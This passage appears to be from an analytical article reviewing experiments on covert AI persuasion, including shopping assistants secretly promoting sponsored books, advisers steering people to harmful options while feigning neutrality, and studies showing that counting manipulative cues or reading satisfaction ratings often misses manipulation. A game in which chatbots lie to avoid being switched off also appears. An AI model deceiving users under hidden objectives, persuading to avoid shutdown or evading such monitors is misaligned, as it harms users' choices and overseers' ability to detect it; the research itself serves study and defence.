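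When the accuracy-bound GPT-4o did argue for a theory, its effect was 64% as large as the ordinary version's. It relied largely on true statements, picking suggestive facts and leaving out context, much as the bookshop's assistant does. Claude Opus 4.6 made far fewer false claims than Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro (41%, compared with 82% and 89%) but was at least as good at spreading the theories, which also shows that persuasion depends little on outright falsehood.

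An experiment with a much older model suggests that deceptive explanations can even be more persuasive than honest ones. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 589 people rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). The participants then saw an AI's verdict on each headline, with or without an explanation written by GPT-3, and could revise their rating. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. Deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.29 points more than honest ones on false headlines and by 0.40 points more on true ones.

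That last comparison probably overstates the power of deception. It counts movement in either direction, and an honest explanation often has less room to change belief, since someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can go up by one point but down by three. The researchers also hadn't planned the comparison in advance. The finding that people resisted bad logic to some extent may be more reliable. In the preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), explanations that didn't support their own conclusion left belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower than explanations that did. GPT-3 wrote many illogical explanations, and newer models make fewer such errors for people to catch.

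### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, people focused on a particular topic because that was the task. In ordinary use, an AI with a hidden objective has to wait until a conversation gives it a chance to pursue that objective. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service to test how much that matters. They recruited registered voters, mostly in California and Florida, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option that 28% of people tried.

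They then randomly assigned 1,422 of 3,160 users to spend eight weeks with a chatbot that had a private instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other users had the ordinary chatbot. The researchers also randomly picked 632 of the others to have one conversation, during the final survey, with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. About four in five of them took that survey.

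Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a margin of error that just reaches zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. In a yes-or-no vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, those effects would equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The effect was small because the chatbot rarely brought up basic income, not because it couldn't persuade people. In a separate test with a set topic, DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82. But when the topic wasn't set, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a subject that connects to jobs, money and automation. After five weeks, two thirds of users had not come across it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics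 to everyone's home page. By the end, 40% of users still had not come across it.

The hidden argument had little effect even on the users it reached. Adjusting for exposure doubles the effect, but only to 0.068. The argument typically took up 54 words of a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open chat, and users who were likely to hear it more often were no more persuaded. Some of the effect may also have faded before it was measured. The effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations gave the AI an opening to raise the subject within a day of the final survey, though that group wasn't random.

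Because people were randomly assigned to chatbots, the experiment is good evidence of what one restrained, hidden instruction does on one topic over two months. It is much weaker evidence of what secrecy itself does. The open conversation was also longer, stuck to the subject and ended moments before people gave their answers, so the tenfold gap can't be attributed to secrecy alone. A cleaner test would keep the conversation the same and vary only whether people knew what the chatbot was trying to do.

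A smaller trial in the same project comes closer to that. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The slant moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topic and the comparison group were different. The results suggest that a slant hidden in a chatbot's instructions works reasonably well once people are discussing the subject it concerns.

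The final survey also asked whether the chatbot seemed to be trying to persuade people. Users whose chatbot had the hidden instruction agreed more, by 0.128 standard deviations. They also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues reasonably see these reactions as a commercial risk for a company that tries the same thing, but they show only very weak detection. Treated as a rough d′, the 0.128 gap is about half the average of 0.24 for people judging human lies. Someone guessing from one user's rating which chatbot that user had would be right about 53% of the time. For the open conversation, the gap was 1.55, and the same guess would be right about 78% of the time.

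This is partly because the subject never came up for many users, so they had nothing to notice. But what little suspicion there was didn't lower their trust in the service, which was about the same in both groups. The participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, so ordinary customers might notice even less.

### Are people gullible?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much less gullible than commonly assumed. In his view, most attempts at mass persuasion fail because people check what they hear against what they already believe, weigh the reasons, and keep track of who has proved unreliable. Costello and colleagues apply a version of this argument to AI. They reason that strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones, and true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, so making fluent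 arguments easy to produce should favour the truth.

Several of the results above fit this. Most quiz takers resisted Claude's wrong answers, and they trusted it less after seeing it argue for one. People were also careful about what they would say in public. In the experiment with the four newest models, Costello and colleagues had participants draft a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory made people much less willing to post in its favour, while arguments for it changed their posts very little, even when their private belief had risen.

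The field experiment also suggests that persuasion has limited reach in daily life. Its effect was about as large as a campaign advertisement's. Elections and voting made up about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. People who do bring up politics tend to have firm views already. The debater study's follow-up also found that much of a single conversation's effect is gone within a year.

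The main weakness of this argument is that vigilance depends on having knowledge to check claims against. A quiz taker who knows the answer can tell when a persuader is misleading them, but someone facing 37 claims in 15 minutes on a subject they know little about mostly can't. The near-zero correlation between inaccurate claims and suspicion of lying is what we would expect if people in that position had stopped trying to spot false claims.

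Small effects in the field also may not carry over to other uses. People rarely bring up politics, but a customer who asks a shop's assistant for a book has already raised the subject the assistant has been told to influence them on. The same goes for a patient asking about a treatment or an overseer reading a model's case for its own work. These people are more like the participants in the open conversations, except that they may not know the AI is taking a side.

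Velez and colleagues raise some of these objections to their own result. Their instruction was deliberately mild, and they changed only the chatbot's prompt, whereas a company could also train the model to persuade. They add that even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. But they also expect that a more divisive issue would have produced an even smaller effect, and that pushing harder would have made the chatbot easier to detect.

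## The shopping assistant that favours sponsored products

Shopping gives an AI the opportunity that the basic income chatbot rarely had. In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues, who wrote the prompt used in the bookshop example, tested how well a shop could steer 2,012 American e-book readers towards sponsored books, and how many noticed.

Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and chose one to receive after the study. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and people unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

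One group used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups chatted with an assistant that showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The assistant ran on one of five models, picked at random: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. In the plain version of the chat, the sponsored book came first but every book kept its catalogue description. In the other three versions, the model wrote the descriptions and had instructions to sell the sponsored book. One of these versions added a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products. Another added instructions to be subtle and avoid raising suspicion.

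| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Named books that were sponsored (among people reporting bias) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Plain chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Persuasion with concealment | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

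Replacing the search page with a chat changed the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 4.4 points, which could be chance. That share more than doubled when the models were told to persuade. The instruction raised it with all five models, to between 48% (GPT-5.2) and 68% (Claude Opus 4.5), though the differences between models could also be chance.

The models praised nearly every sponsored book, so praise couldn't explain why only some conversations ended in a sale. The best predictors of a sale were caveats about the competing books and unenthusiastic descriptions of them, followed by claims that the sponsored book suited the particular reader. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. If these tactics did cause sales, much of the persuasion was in the descriptions of books the customer passed over, where few people would look for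 a sales pitch.

### What the detection score measures

After choosing a book, participants answered the question "Did you notice any bias" about the recommendations. Those who said yes saw every book the system had recommended to them and ticked the ones it had seemed biased towards. Each participant scored the share of their ticked books that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The detection score is the average across the group.

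This score is the share of the books a person ticked that were sponsored. Someone who ticks two books, one of them sponsored, scores 50%, while someone who ticks a single sponsored book and overlooks three others scores 100%. The 17.9% is therefore not the share of people who noticed the assistant's bias. The closest figure to that is the 22.3% who reported any bias at all.

A false alarm rate is harder to find, because every version of the shop promoted something. The plain chat is the closest to an honest assistant, since its descriptions were neutral, and 10.7% of its users reported bias. Treating that figure as the false alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.48 for the persuasive assistant and 0.19 for the one told to conceal its purpose. The average d′ for people judging human lies was 0.24. Shoppers facing the persuasive assistant were about as unwilling to accuse as the reluctant judge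 in the earlier example (c is about 1), but had less than half that judge's sensitivity. These figures are rough, because the plain chat did put sponsored books first and some of the users who reported bias there may have noticed that.

Nearly four in five people who dealt with the persuasive assistant noticed nothing. But among those who did notice, 80% of the books they named were sponsored, compared with about 20% if they had ticked books at random. Most shoppers lacked a reason to become suspicious, which is roughly what truth-default theory would predict.

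Only 90 people in that group reported bias, and they were probably the most attentive shoppers or the ones whose assistant was most blatantly biased. Someone who needed prompting to become suspicious might be worse at naming the right book, so these results don't show that anyone could do it once alerted.

### Concealment costs sales

Telling the models to hide their purpose lowered the detection score from 17.9% to 9.5%. It also lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%.

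The plain chat helps to show what happened. Compared with it, open-throttle persuasion won over an extra 34 people in every hundred and led an extra 12 to report bias. With concealment the extra sales fell to 14 and the extra reports to 4. Both shrank by about the same proportion, so in either case the operator gained roughly three sales for each additional person who noticed something. (The 4 is small enough to be chance, so the ratio is very uncertain.)

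This suggests that the models hid their purpose mainly by promoting the sponsored books less strongly. They claimed less often that a sponsored book suited the user especially well, and they added fewer caveats to the competing books. They also described the competing books more fully, partly because the prompt asked for descriptions of similar length. Salvi and colleagues calculate that such differences in tactics and wording statistically account for more than 90% of the lost sales.

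This trade-off gives customers some protection, because a retailer that wants secrecy has to give up some influence. How much it gives up may depend on the model. Concealment cut the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 64% to 29% with DeepSeek v3.2, but only from 63% to 51% with Gemini 3 Pro. Each of these figures is based on about 80 people, and no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The experiment also does not imply that a model better at subtle persuasion would have to lose as much influence.

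A retailer may also see little need for secrecy. People rated their experience with the persuasive assistant 4.16 out of 5, the same as with the plain chat and higher than with the search page (3.85).

### Why the "Sponsored" label did so little

Labels are the standard remedy for hidden advertising, and Salvi and colleagues expected theirs to work. With labels, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The margin of error runs from a 15-point drop to a 4-point rise, so a modest benefit remains possible. The comparison is also slightly weakened because the researchers ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, with separate groups of recruits. More than half of the people who received a warning and saw the labels still picked a sponsored book.

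More surprisingly, 60% of them reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to the way the assistant argued. The wording of the question could explain some of these answers more simply. A shopper who has seen a clearly marked advertisement may not think of it as bias, so the 35.1% score probably understates how many people knew which books the shop was promoting. Even if more people knew, that wouldn't mean the label protected them any better.

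A "sponsored" label on one book doesn't show customers that the sponsorship is also why the model added a caveat about the book next to it. The models used much the same tactics with the label as without it, and occasionally even presented sponsorship as a mark of quality.

Labels can also fail because people don't notice them. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot for writing, planning and similar tasks, and most of them got answers that included product advertisements. About half of those shown a "Sponsored" notice said they hadn't noticed it, and only a handful clicked on it. Most people who received advertisements noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references, which made the chatbot seem better sourced.

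Labels on other kinds of AI influence have had similar results. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people in which a notice that an AI tended to flatter its users slightly lowered participants' trust in it but had limited effect on how far its advice swayed them. Other experiments have tested a separate remedy, warnings that appear at the moment of manipulation.

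### What people did when they learned the truth

Before revealing anything, Salvi and colleagues offered each participant a dollar in place of the chosen book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. The researchers then explained the experiment, showed participants which books had been sponsored, and let them choose again.

The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points in the plain chat and by a negligible 1.2 points on the search page. These figures count everyone, including the majority who had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. In the main persuasion group, about 152 people had kept the book, and 26 of them, or about one in six, now gave it up. Five people switched from the dollar to the book.

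The dollar test is weak evidence for Salvi and colleagues' conclusion that the models "generated genuine conviction". More than 60% of every group preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost seven dollars, so few people can have felt strongly about their choice. (Participants never received e-books. Because of a logistical problem, the researchers paid them the book's price instead, but nobody knew that when choosing.) A safer conclusion is that persuaded customers showed no sign of being less content with their books than anyone else, at least until they learned how they had come to pick them.

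The group with labels reacted as strongly as the others, although the labels had already identified the sponsored books. The explanation may have affected them more than the labels did because it also described the assistant's behaviour.

### Two novels and a suspicious audience

An earlier experiment found much higher detection. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in the UK spent ten minutes with an assistant running on GPT-4 and then said which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy. The researchers prompted the model to steer people subtly towards *Norwegian Wood* or *Kafka on the Shore*, depending on the group, and to keep its facts accurate.

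One participant said that fantasy and crime were their favourite genres. The assistant was promoting *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story. It wrote that *Kafka on the Shore*, which has talking cats, sounded closer to the participant's taste, but that reading outside one's usual genres is exciting. A few messages later, the participant called this a compelling argument and chose *Norwegian Wood*.

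Reversing the direction of the steering changed about 36% of choices. The researchers asked participants whether the assistant had been trying to influence them. Of the participants, 61% said yes, and 96.3% of those named the right book. With only two books, a guess is right half the time, so only about 7% of the people who said yes were probably guessing. The phrase "without detection" in the paper's title fits the 39% who did not say yes.

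The steering still worked on people who noticed it. The effect was somewhat larger among those who hadn't, though the evidence for that difference is weak. The experiment can't show how much protection awareness gives, because noticing wasn't randomly assigned and the people who noticed may have had the pushiest conversations. But the label experiment did control what people knew, and it also suggests that steering can work on people who are aware of it. Following a recommendation after recognising the seller's motive isn't necessarily foolish. The seller's reasons may be good, and someone with no strong preference between two novels loses little by accepting them.

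Several differences probably explain why 61% noticed in the older experiment and 22% in the newer one. Werner and colleagues told participants at the start that the assistant represented a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, so the newer study's labelled group, where 40% reported bias, is a fairer comparison. A slant is also easier to see with two books than with five or more, and the assistant in the older study mentioned the promoted novel about 15 times per conversation and its rival about 9 times. Participants there had to keep talking for ten minutes, whereas the whole newer study took about 11 minutes, including surveys. They were asked a more pointed question, about attempts to influence a choice rather than "bias", and could earn a £2 bonus for correct answers. The older model may also have been clumsier. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative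 importance is unknown.

Neither experiment included an assistant with no product to promote. Some people would presumably have accused that assistant of promoting one too, particularly after hearing that it worked for a seller that preferred certain products.

### Cheap books and late questions

Little is at stake in choosing a novel, so people might examine advice about a pension more carefully. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look up the books online, which removed the outside information that helps people most in catching human lies. Both features of the study probably made the assistant look harder to resist than it would be for an expensive purchase. But a real retailer could promote whichever product best matched the customer, instead of one picked at random, and could do so over many visits.

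The sponsored books may also have suited their readers. The assistant drew all five books from the closest matches to the customer's request, so it often replaced one suitable novel with another. Real conflicts of interest can harm users more. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, found that most of the models they tested put the company's incentives ahead of the user in a range of such conflicts. Grok 4.1 Fast, for instance, recommended a sponsored product at almost twice the price 83% of the time. Experiments with advisers that steer people towards plainly worse options test whether people resist when the choice matters more.

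Both studies asked about bias only after people had chosen. Some participants may have become suspicious only when they read the question, then looked back over the conversation and worked out which book the assistant had favoured. Others may have suspected something at the time but dismissed it. The answers don't show how many people were suspicious early enough to choose differently.

Future assistants could also be biased in ways that are harder to notice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a synthetic test to study an assistant that is biased only in its questions. The assistant asks about a quality the sponsored product does well on, but not about one the customer may care about more. A separate program, which has no information about the sponsorship, then makes an honest recommendation from the answers. In the bookshop, such an assistant might ask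 about pace and never about endings. A customer could compare all five descriptions closely and find nothing wrong with them.

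## The adviser instructed to steer people to a worse choice

Shoppers who took a sponsored novel may have lost nothing by it, but people might be more careful or suspicious when an adviser recommends something that is bad for them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. PNAS published the final version in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*.

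Each participant worked through three problems. Some participants had problems about money (choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss supplement and an online clothes shop), and others had personal ones (a poor self-image, a quarrel with a close friend and a harsh boss). Every problem came with a ready-made description of what the user needed and four options, one designed to be best and three to be harmful. The tracker buyer, for instance, had an iPhone and $150 to spend. The best option cost $140 and had thousands of good reviews. The others were a $130 pre-order with no reviews, a $160 model with more features than the buyer had asked for, and a $120 model that needed a monthly subscription. In the personal problems, the best option was to tackle the difficulty actively, and the harmful ones were to withdraw, to vent or to blame oneself.

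Participants rated the four options from 1 to 10, discussed them with an adviser running on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral adviser had instructions to help the user find the most suitable option. A second adviser had a hidden objective of earning points. It would get 100 if the user ended up preferring one particular harmful option (for the tracker, the pre-order), 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the best one. It also had instructions to "maintain a display of neutrality". A third adviser had the same objective and had to pick one of eleven influence tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency, at every turn. All three had the user's personality test results.

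| Problem and adviser | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the best option | Called the adviser helpful | Mentioned a possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0 of 40 |
| Money, hidden objective | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 5 of 38 |
| Money, hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 11 of 38 |
| Personal, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.2% | 1 of 39 |
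| Personal, hidden objective | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.5% | 3 of 37 |
| Personal, hidden objective and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 4 of 41 |

The first two columns come from the preprint and count decisions, three per person. The preprint's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% instead of the table's 61.4% and 28.3%, but only the table's figures fit a full breakdown that adds up to 100%. After talking to either manipulative adviser, people favoured the best product in only about 15% of money decisions, compared with 48% after talking to the neutral one. Much of the harm therefore came from people losing help they would otherwise have received.

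According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the published version puts the shift towards worse options at up to 38 percentage points for money and 20 for personal problems. It also reports that the manipulative advisers multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they grow faster than the chance itself. The rise from 28.3% to 61.4% in the table, for example, makes bad moves about twice as common but multiplies their odds by four. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users into making bad decisions* confused odds with frequency, reporting that people chose badly "about five to eight times more often".

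### Were the worse options really worse?

Even with the neutral adviser, people moved to a harmful option in more than a quarter of money decisions. One reason is that the researchers counted a switch from one harmful option to another as a harmful move. Another may be that some of the best options weren't obviously best. For example, the recommended tracker was described as one that "works best with Android devices", but the buyer had an iPhone. Paying $10 over budget for a tracker that worked seamlessly with the phone wasn't clearly a mistake.

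This doesn't undo the main result, because people were randomly assigned to advisers and everyone saw the same options. But it makes it harder to say how much people were giving up. The stakes were also imaginary. Participants played a user with somebody else's needs, the products had no brand names, and nobody bought anything. The bonus went to the participants who had the best conversations and finished on time, so they earned nothing extra for choosing well.

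Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Greubel, Guhling and Herweg of the University of Bayreuth had 3,700 people build a savings plan and choose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider charged a small commission on each contribution and took 9% of the final pot, while the other charged three times the commission and took 3%. The choice had a provably right answer because, for any given contribution, one provider left the saver better off whatever the index did.

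Without advice, 64% of people chose the better provider. Others could consult a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini that covertly promoted one provider, chosen by coin flip. When it promoted the better provider, 87% chose correctly, and when it promoted the worse one, 34% did. In neutral test runs, the model identified the better provider 99% of the time.

The honest promotion removed 64% of the errors people made alone, and the dishonest promotion removed 47% of their correct choices. Honest promotion had some advantage here, as it did with the quiz takers who argued with Claude. A warning didn't protect people from the dishonest version. In another group, people learned that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice, and 35% chose correctly when it promoted the worse provider. They still had to compare the fees, which was the hard part.

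A human adviser working for a £2.50 commission did less damage. When human advisers promoted the worse provider, 49% of investors still chose correctly.

### What "helpful" says about detection

Between 76% and 87% of the people who interacted with one of the manipulative advisers in Sabour and colleagues' preprint called it helpful. The researchers took this to mean that participants were "largely unaware of the agents' manipulative intents".

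A person can find an adviser helpful because it explained the options clearly and still think it was pushing something. Nobody asked participants whether the adviser had a motive of its own. They answered an open question about how helpful it was, and the researchers sorted the answers into helpful or not. They also described their overall impressions, which the researchers searched for any mention of influence. In the money group whose adviser had the list of tactics, 30 of 38 people called it helpful and 11 mentioned a possible motive, so at least three did both.

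Silence is also poor evidence that someone noticed nothing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in data analysis work with an AI agent on a task with several decisions. At each one, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists didn't know about this and went along with the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent, though they obviously knew they had worked with one. The comparison is loose, because they were explaining their own decisions and the agent argued honestly, but it shows how much people can leave out when nobody asks for it.

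In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the people who said their adviser might have a motive were nearly always right. Across both kinds of problem, 23 of the 154 people with a manipulative adviser mentioned one, compared with one of the 79 people with a neutral adviser. If each mention counts as an accusation, the hit rate is 15%, the false alarm rate is 1.3% and d′ is about 1.2, far above the 0.24 for people judging human lies. Participants were also extremely reluctant to accuse (c is about 1.6). The d′ estimate is fragile, though, because one more false accusation would cut it to 0.9 and the researchers sorted the comments themselves.

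The result is still more hopeful than the helpfulness ratings suggest. The 15% is probably a lower limit on how many people noticed something, since more would presumably have voiced suspicion if asked directly, as may have happened in the experiment with the two Murakami novels. But a direct question would also have made more people voice suspicion of the neutral adviser, and nobody knows how the two increases would compare.

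Satisfaction ratings are a poor way to detect an adviser's hidden objective. With the money problems, 97.5% of people called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% when the adviser had a hidden objective, a drop that could be chance. The share fell to 78.9% when the adviser also had tactics, which probably isn't chance. An operator who saw that four in five users were satisfied would have no reason to investigate. The ratings gave even less warning with personal problems, where the adviser with only a hidden objective got the same rating as the neutral one and few people mentioned a motive.

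Sabour and colleagues' results give an organisation little basis for avoiding this problem by choosing people who are hard to steer. They used 27 measures, including personality, self-esteem, education and trust in AI, and two kinds of problem. They report that people with lower self-esteem were more easily led on money, and that people who felt more bound by social norms did better on personal problems. These were the only two statistically significant results, and about three would be expected by chance alone.

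### Why a list of tactics added so little

The adviser with eleven tactics shifted no more decisions than the one without them. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough by itself to shift decisions.

However, the adviser without the list was still told to steer the user subtly, appear balanced and tailor its advice to the user's personality. GPT-4o could probably use flattery without the list anyway, because its training text included plenty of salesmanship. The experiment compared an adviser that could use any method with one that had to choose from the list. It didn't test an adviser that was given a goal but not encouraged to hide it.

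The comparison was also small, with 38 people in each money group. By a rough calculation, the tactics could have done anything from helping by about 11 percentage points to hurting by about 14. By their ratings, people ended up liking the promoted option slightly more with the tactics than without them on money problems, and slightly less on personal ones, but either difference could be chance.

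The third adviser's tactics are more informative. It had to name one with each reply, and more than four fifths of its replies used one of four mild ones: associating the promoted option with pleasant feelings, drawing attention away from drawbacks, presenting drawbacks as benefits, or flattering the user. Guilt, urgency, made-up information and attempts to make users doubt their own judgement together accounted for about 12% of replies on money and 10% on personal problems. Someone watching for false deadlines and invented experts would have found nothing wrong with most of the conversation. The common tactics are hard to use as evidence of dishonesty, because a friend who likes a product will also describe how nice it is to own.

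More people mentioned a motive when the adviser had the list of tactics. On money problems, 29% did, compared with 13% when the adviser didn't have the list. That difference could be chance too, but if it is real, the tactics made the adviser easier to notice without making it more effective. A reviewer who looked for tactics would then tend to catch the adviser with the list and pass the one without it, which did just as much harm.

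### Counting manipulative cues

In a much larger project at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether visible manipulation correlates with success. They used Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

The researchers separately measured what they call propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative cues, such as exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information, which they counted in the transcripts. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs and actions changed.

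Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, exchanged at least five messages with the model, and then rated the belief again. One version of the model had a covert goal and was told to use particular manipulative cues. Another had the covert goal but was told not to deceive, and was not told to manipulate. A comparison group turned over information cards instead of chatting. Afterwards, people could act on their view, once by making a commitment in principle and once with money. The finance studies used simulated investments and the health studies looked at which dietary supplements people preferred, according to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a summary of the project by Google DeepMind.

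As expected, the model used the most manipulative cues when told to. But the number of cues did not consistently predict whether it succeeded.

Counting cues takes little work and needs no volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues had suggested that developers could use cues to estimate a model's manipulative power before release, if cues turned out to be closely linked to success. An overseer who reads transcripts for signs of manipulation relies on the same link. On this evidence, the overseer could flag transcripts that changed nobody's mind and miss ones that changed many people's.

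The studies don't settle which of several possible explanations is right. Persuasion came mostly from facts and evidence in the political experiments described earlier, and a slanted selection of facts may contain no cue that a checker would count. Heavy-handed cues may put some people off. A model may also use more cues with people who resist, in which case the conversations with the most cues would include many of its failures, even if each cue helped a little. King adds that some tactics may be more likely than others to lead to harmful outcomes, so a checker who knew which tactics these were might do better than one who counted them all.

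The model was least effective on health, and its success in one domain did not predict its success in another. Results also differed significantly between the three countries, and Akbulut and colleagues warn against assuming that findings from one region hold elsewhere.

The comparison group read information cards that were themselves slanted towards one side, so the efficacy results show only how much a slanted chat adds to slanted reading. The studies had no honest chatbot, so some of the added effect may be ordinary persuasion. This is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and don't attribute all of it to manipulation.

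### Predicting who has been moved

Shen and colleagues reached a similar result with everyday advice. Their 1,035 participants in the US and UK picked a question they might really ask, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Some advisers had no hidden incentive, some had a harmful one, such as making the user dependent on the AI, collecting personal data or selling something, and some had a benign counterpart. The researchers also varied whether the adviser knew the user's background.

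Before and after the conversation, people rated a statement connected to the possible incentive from 0 to 100. Those who asked about investing, for example, rated the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. The outcome was how many points the rating moved, in either direction. Ratings moved by almost the same amount in a smaller repeat with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

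Four existing schemes for spotting manipulation or persuasion failed to track this movement. Part of the failure may come from the outcome measure, which ignores direction. An adviser that pushed so hard that the user moved 20 points the other way would count as having the same effect as one that won the user over by 20 points. But a scheme still has a serious gap if it can't distinguish conversations that moved someone in either direction from those that didn't.

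Shen and colleagues then used language models to predict, from each conversation, how far the person's belief had moved. This worked better, with a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 between the predicted and real changes, so the predictions accounted for about 9% to 25% of the variation. Some models' predictions were consistently too high and others' too low.

Predictions of that quality are too rough for judging a single conversation, but they could help an overseer with thousands of transcripts decide which to read first. The overseer could not use them to identify dishonest advisers, because good advice changes people's minds too. An honest adviser may, for example, persuade someone not to put their savings into a single risky share.

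## Questioning two AIs when one may lie

The people in the advice experiments had no particular reason to suspect their adviser and no honest one to compare it with. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) provides both in a detective game. The player questions two chatbots, knowing that exactly one has permission to lie, and then decides which one to shut off.

Both chatbots run on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The player can put up to four questions to each, in any order, and neither chatbot sees the other's conversation. Both have instructions to persuade the detective to keep them switched on. The honest one must always tell the truth, while the other may lie but doesn't have to. This makes the game harder than the old riddle about two guards, one of whom always lies, because the player can't rely on consistent lying to work out the truth.

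### An alibi with no records behind it

In one of the game's three cases, someone sent an insulting email from a science festival's official account at 8:45 p.m. The suspects are two chatbots that handle the festival's communications. The guilty one exploited a weakness in the account to cause disruption. The innocent one was running routine system checks, but it has instructions to mention this only if the detective explicitly asks.

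A player could ask both chatbots what they were doing between 8:15 and 8:45, then press for details, such as which checks they ran and who could confirm it. But even the innocent chatbot lacks these details because its alibi is a single sentence in its prompt, so it has to improvise or admit that it can't say more. The player also has no access logs to check the alibis against, the way an investigator could check a human suspect's alibi against a train ticket.

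A player might be able to tell the chatbots apart by asking how long the attack would take. Only the innocent chatbot's prompt includes the detail that an AI would need exactly half an hour to send the email. (In the paper's description of the case, both chatbots know this, but the prompts in its appendix give it only to the innocent one.) The innocent chatbot can therefore answer precisely, while the guilty one has to guess or evade. But a player could easily take precise knowledge of the crime as a sign of guilt.

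### Slightly better than guessing

Visitors to a science festival played the game in Italian over three days, on a shared computer and without any training. They started 467 games and finished 415. They picked the liar in 235 of those, or 56.6%, where guessing would give 50%. If every game was independent of the others, the margin of error comes from the usual formula:

standard error = √(0.566 × 0.434 / 415) = 2.4 percentage points

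The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from about 52% to 61%. By this calculation, players did slightly better than chance.

The games probably weren't all independent. Anyone could play again, with the roles reassigned at random, and the software didn't record who was playing. Ten games by one person give less information about people in general than ten games by ten people, so the true interval is wider. It would reach 50% if the 415 games gave only as much information as about 215 independent ones. Replays may also have raised the score, so first-time players may have done worse than 56.6%. The game reveals the liar after each verdict and lets the player reread the conversations, so someone who had seen the innocent chatbot's alibi once could recognise it the next time.

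A choice between two suspects is easier than a verdict on one, because the player only has to decide which seems more dishonest and can't fail by trusting everybody. The formula for sensitivity allows for this:

d′ = √2 × z(0.566) = 0.24

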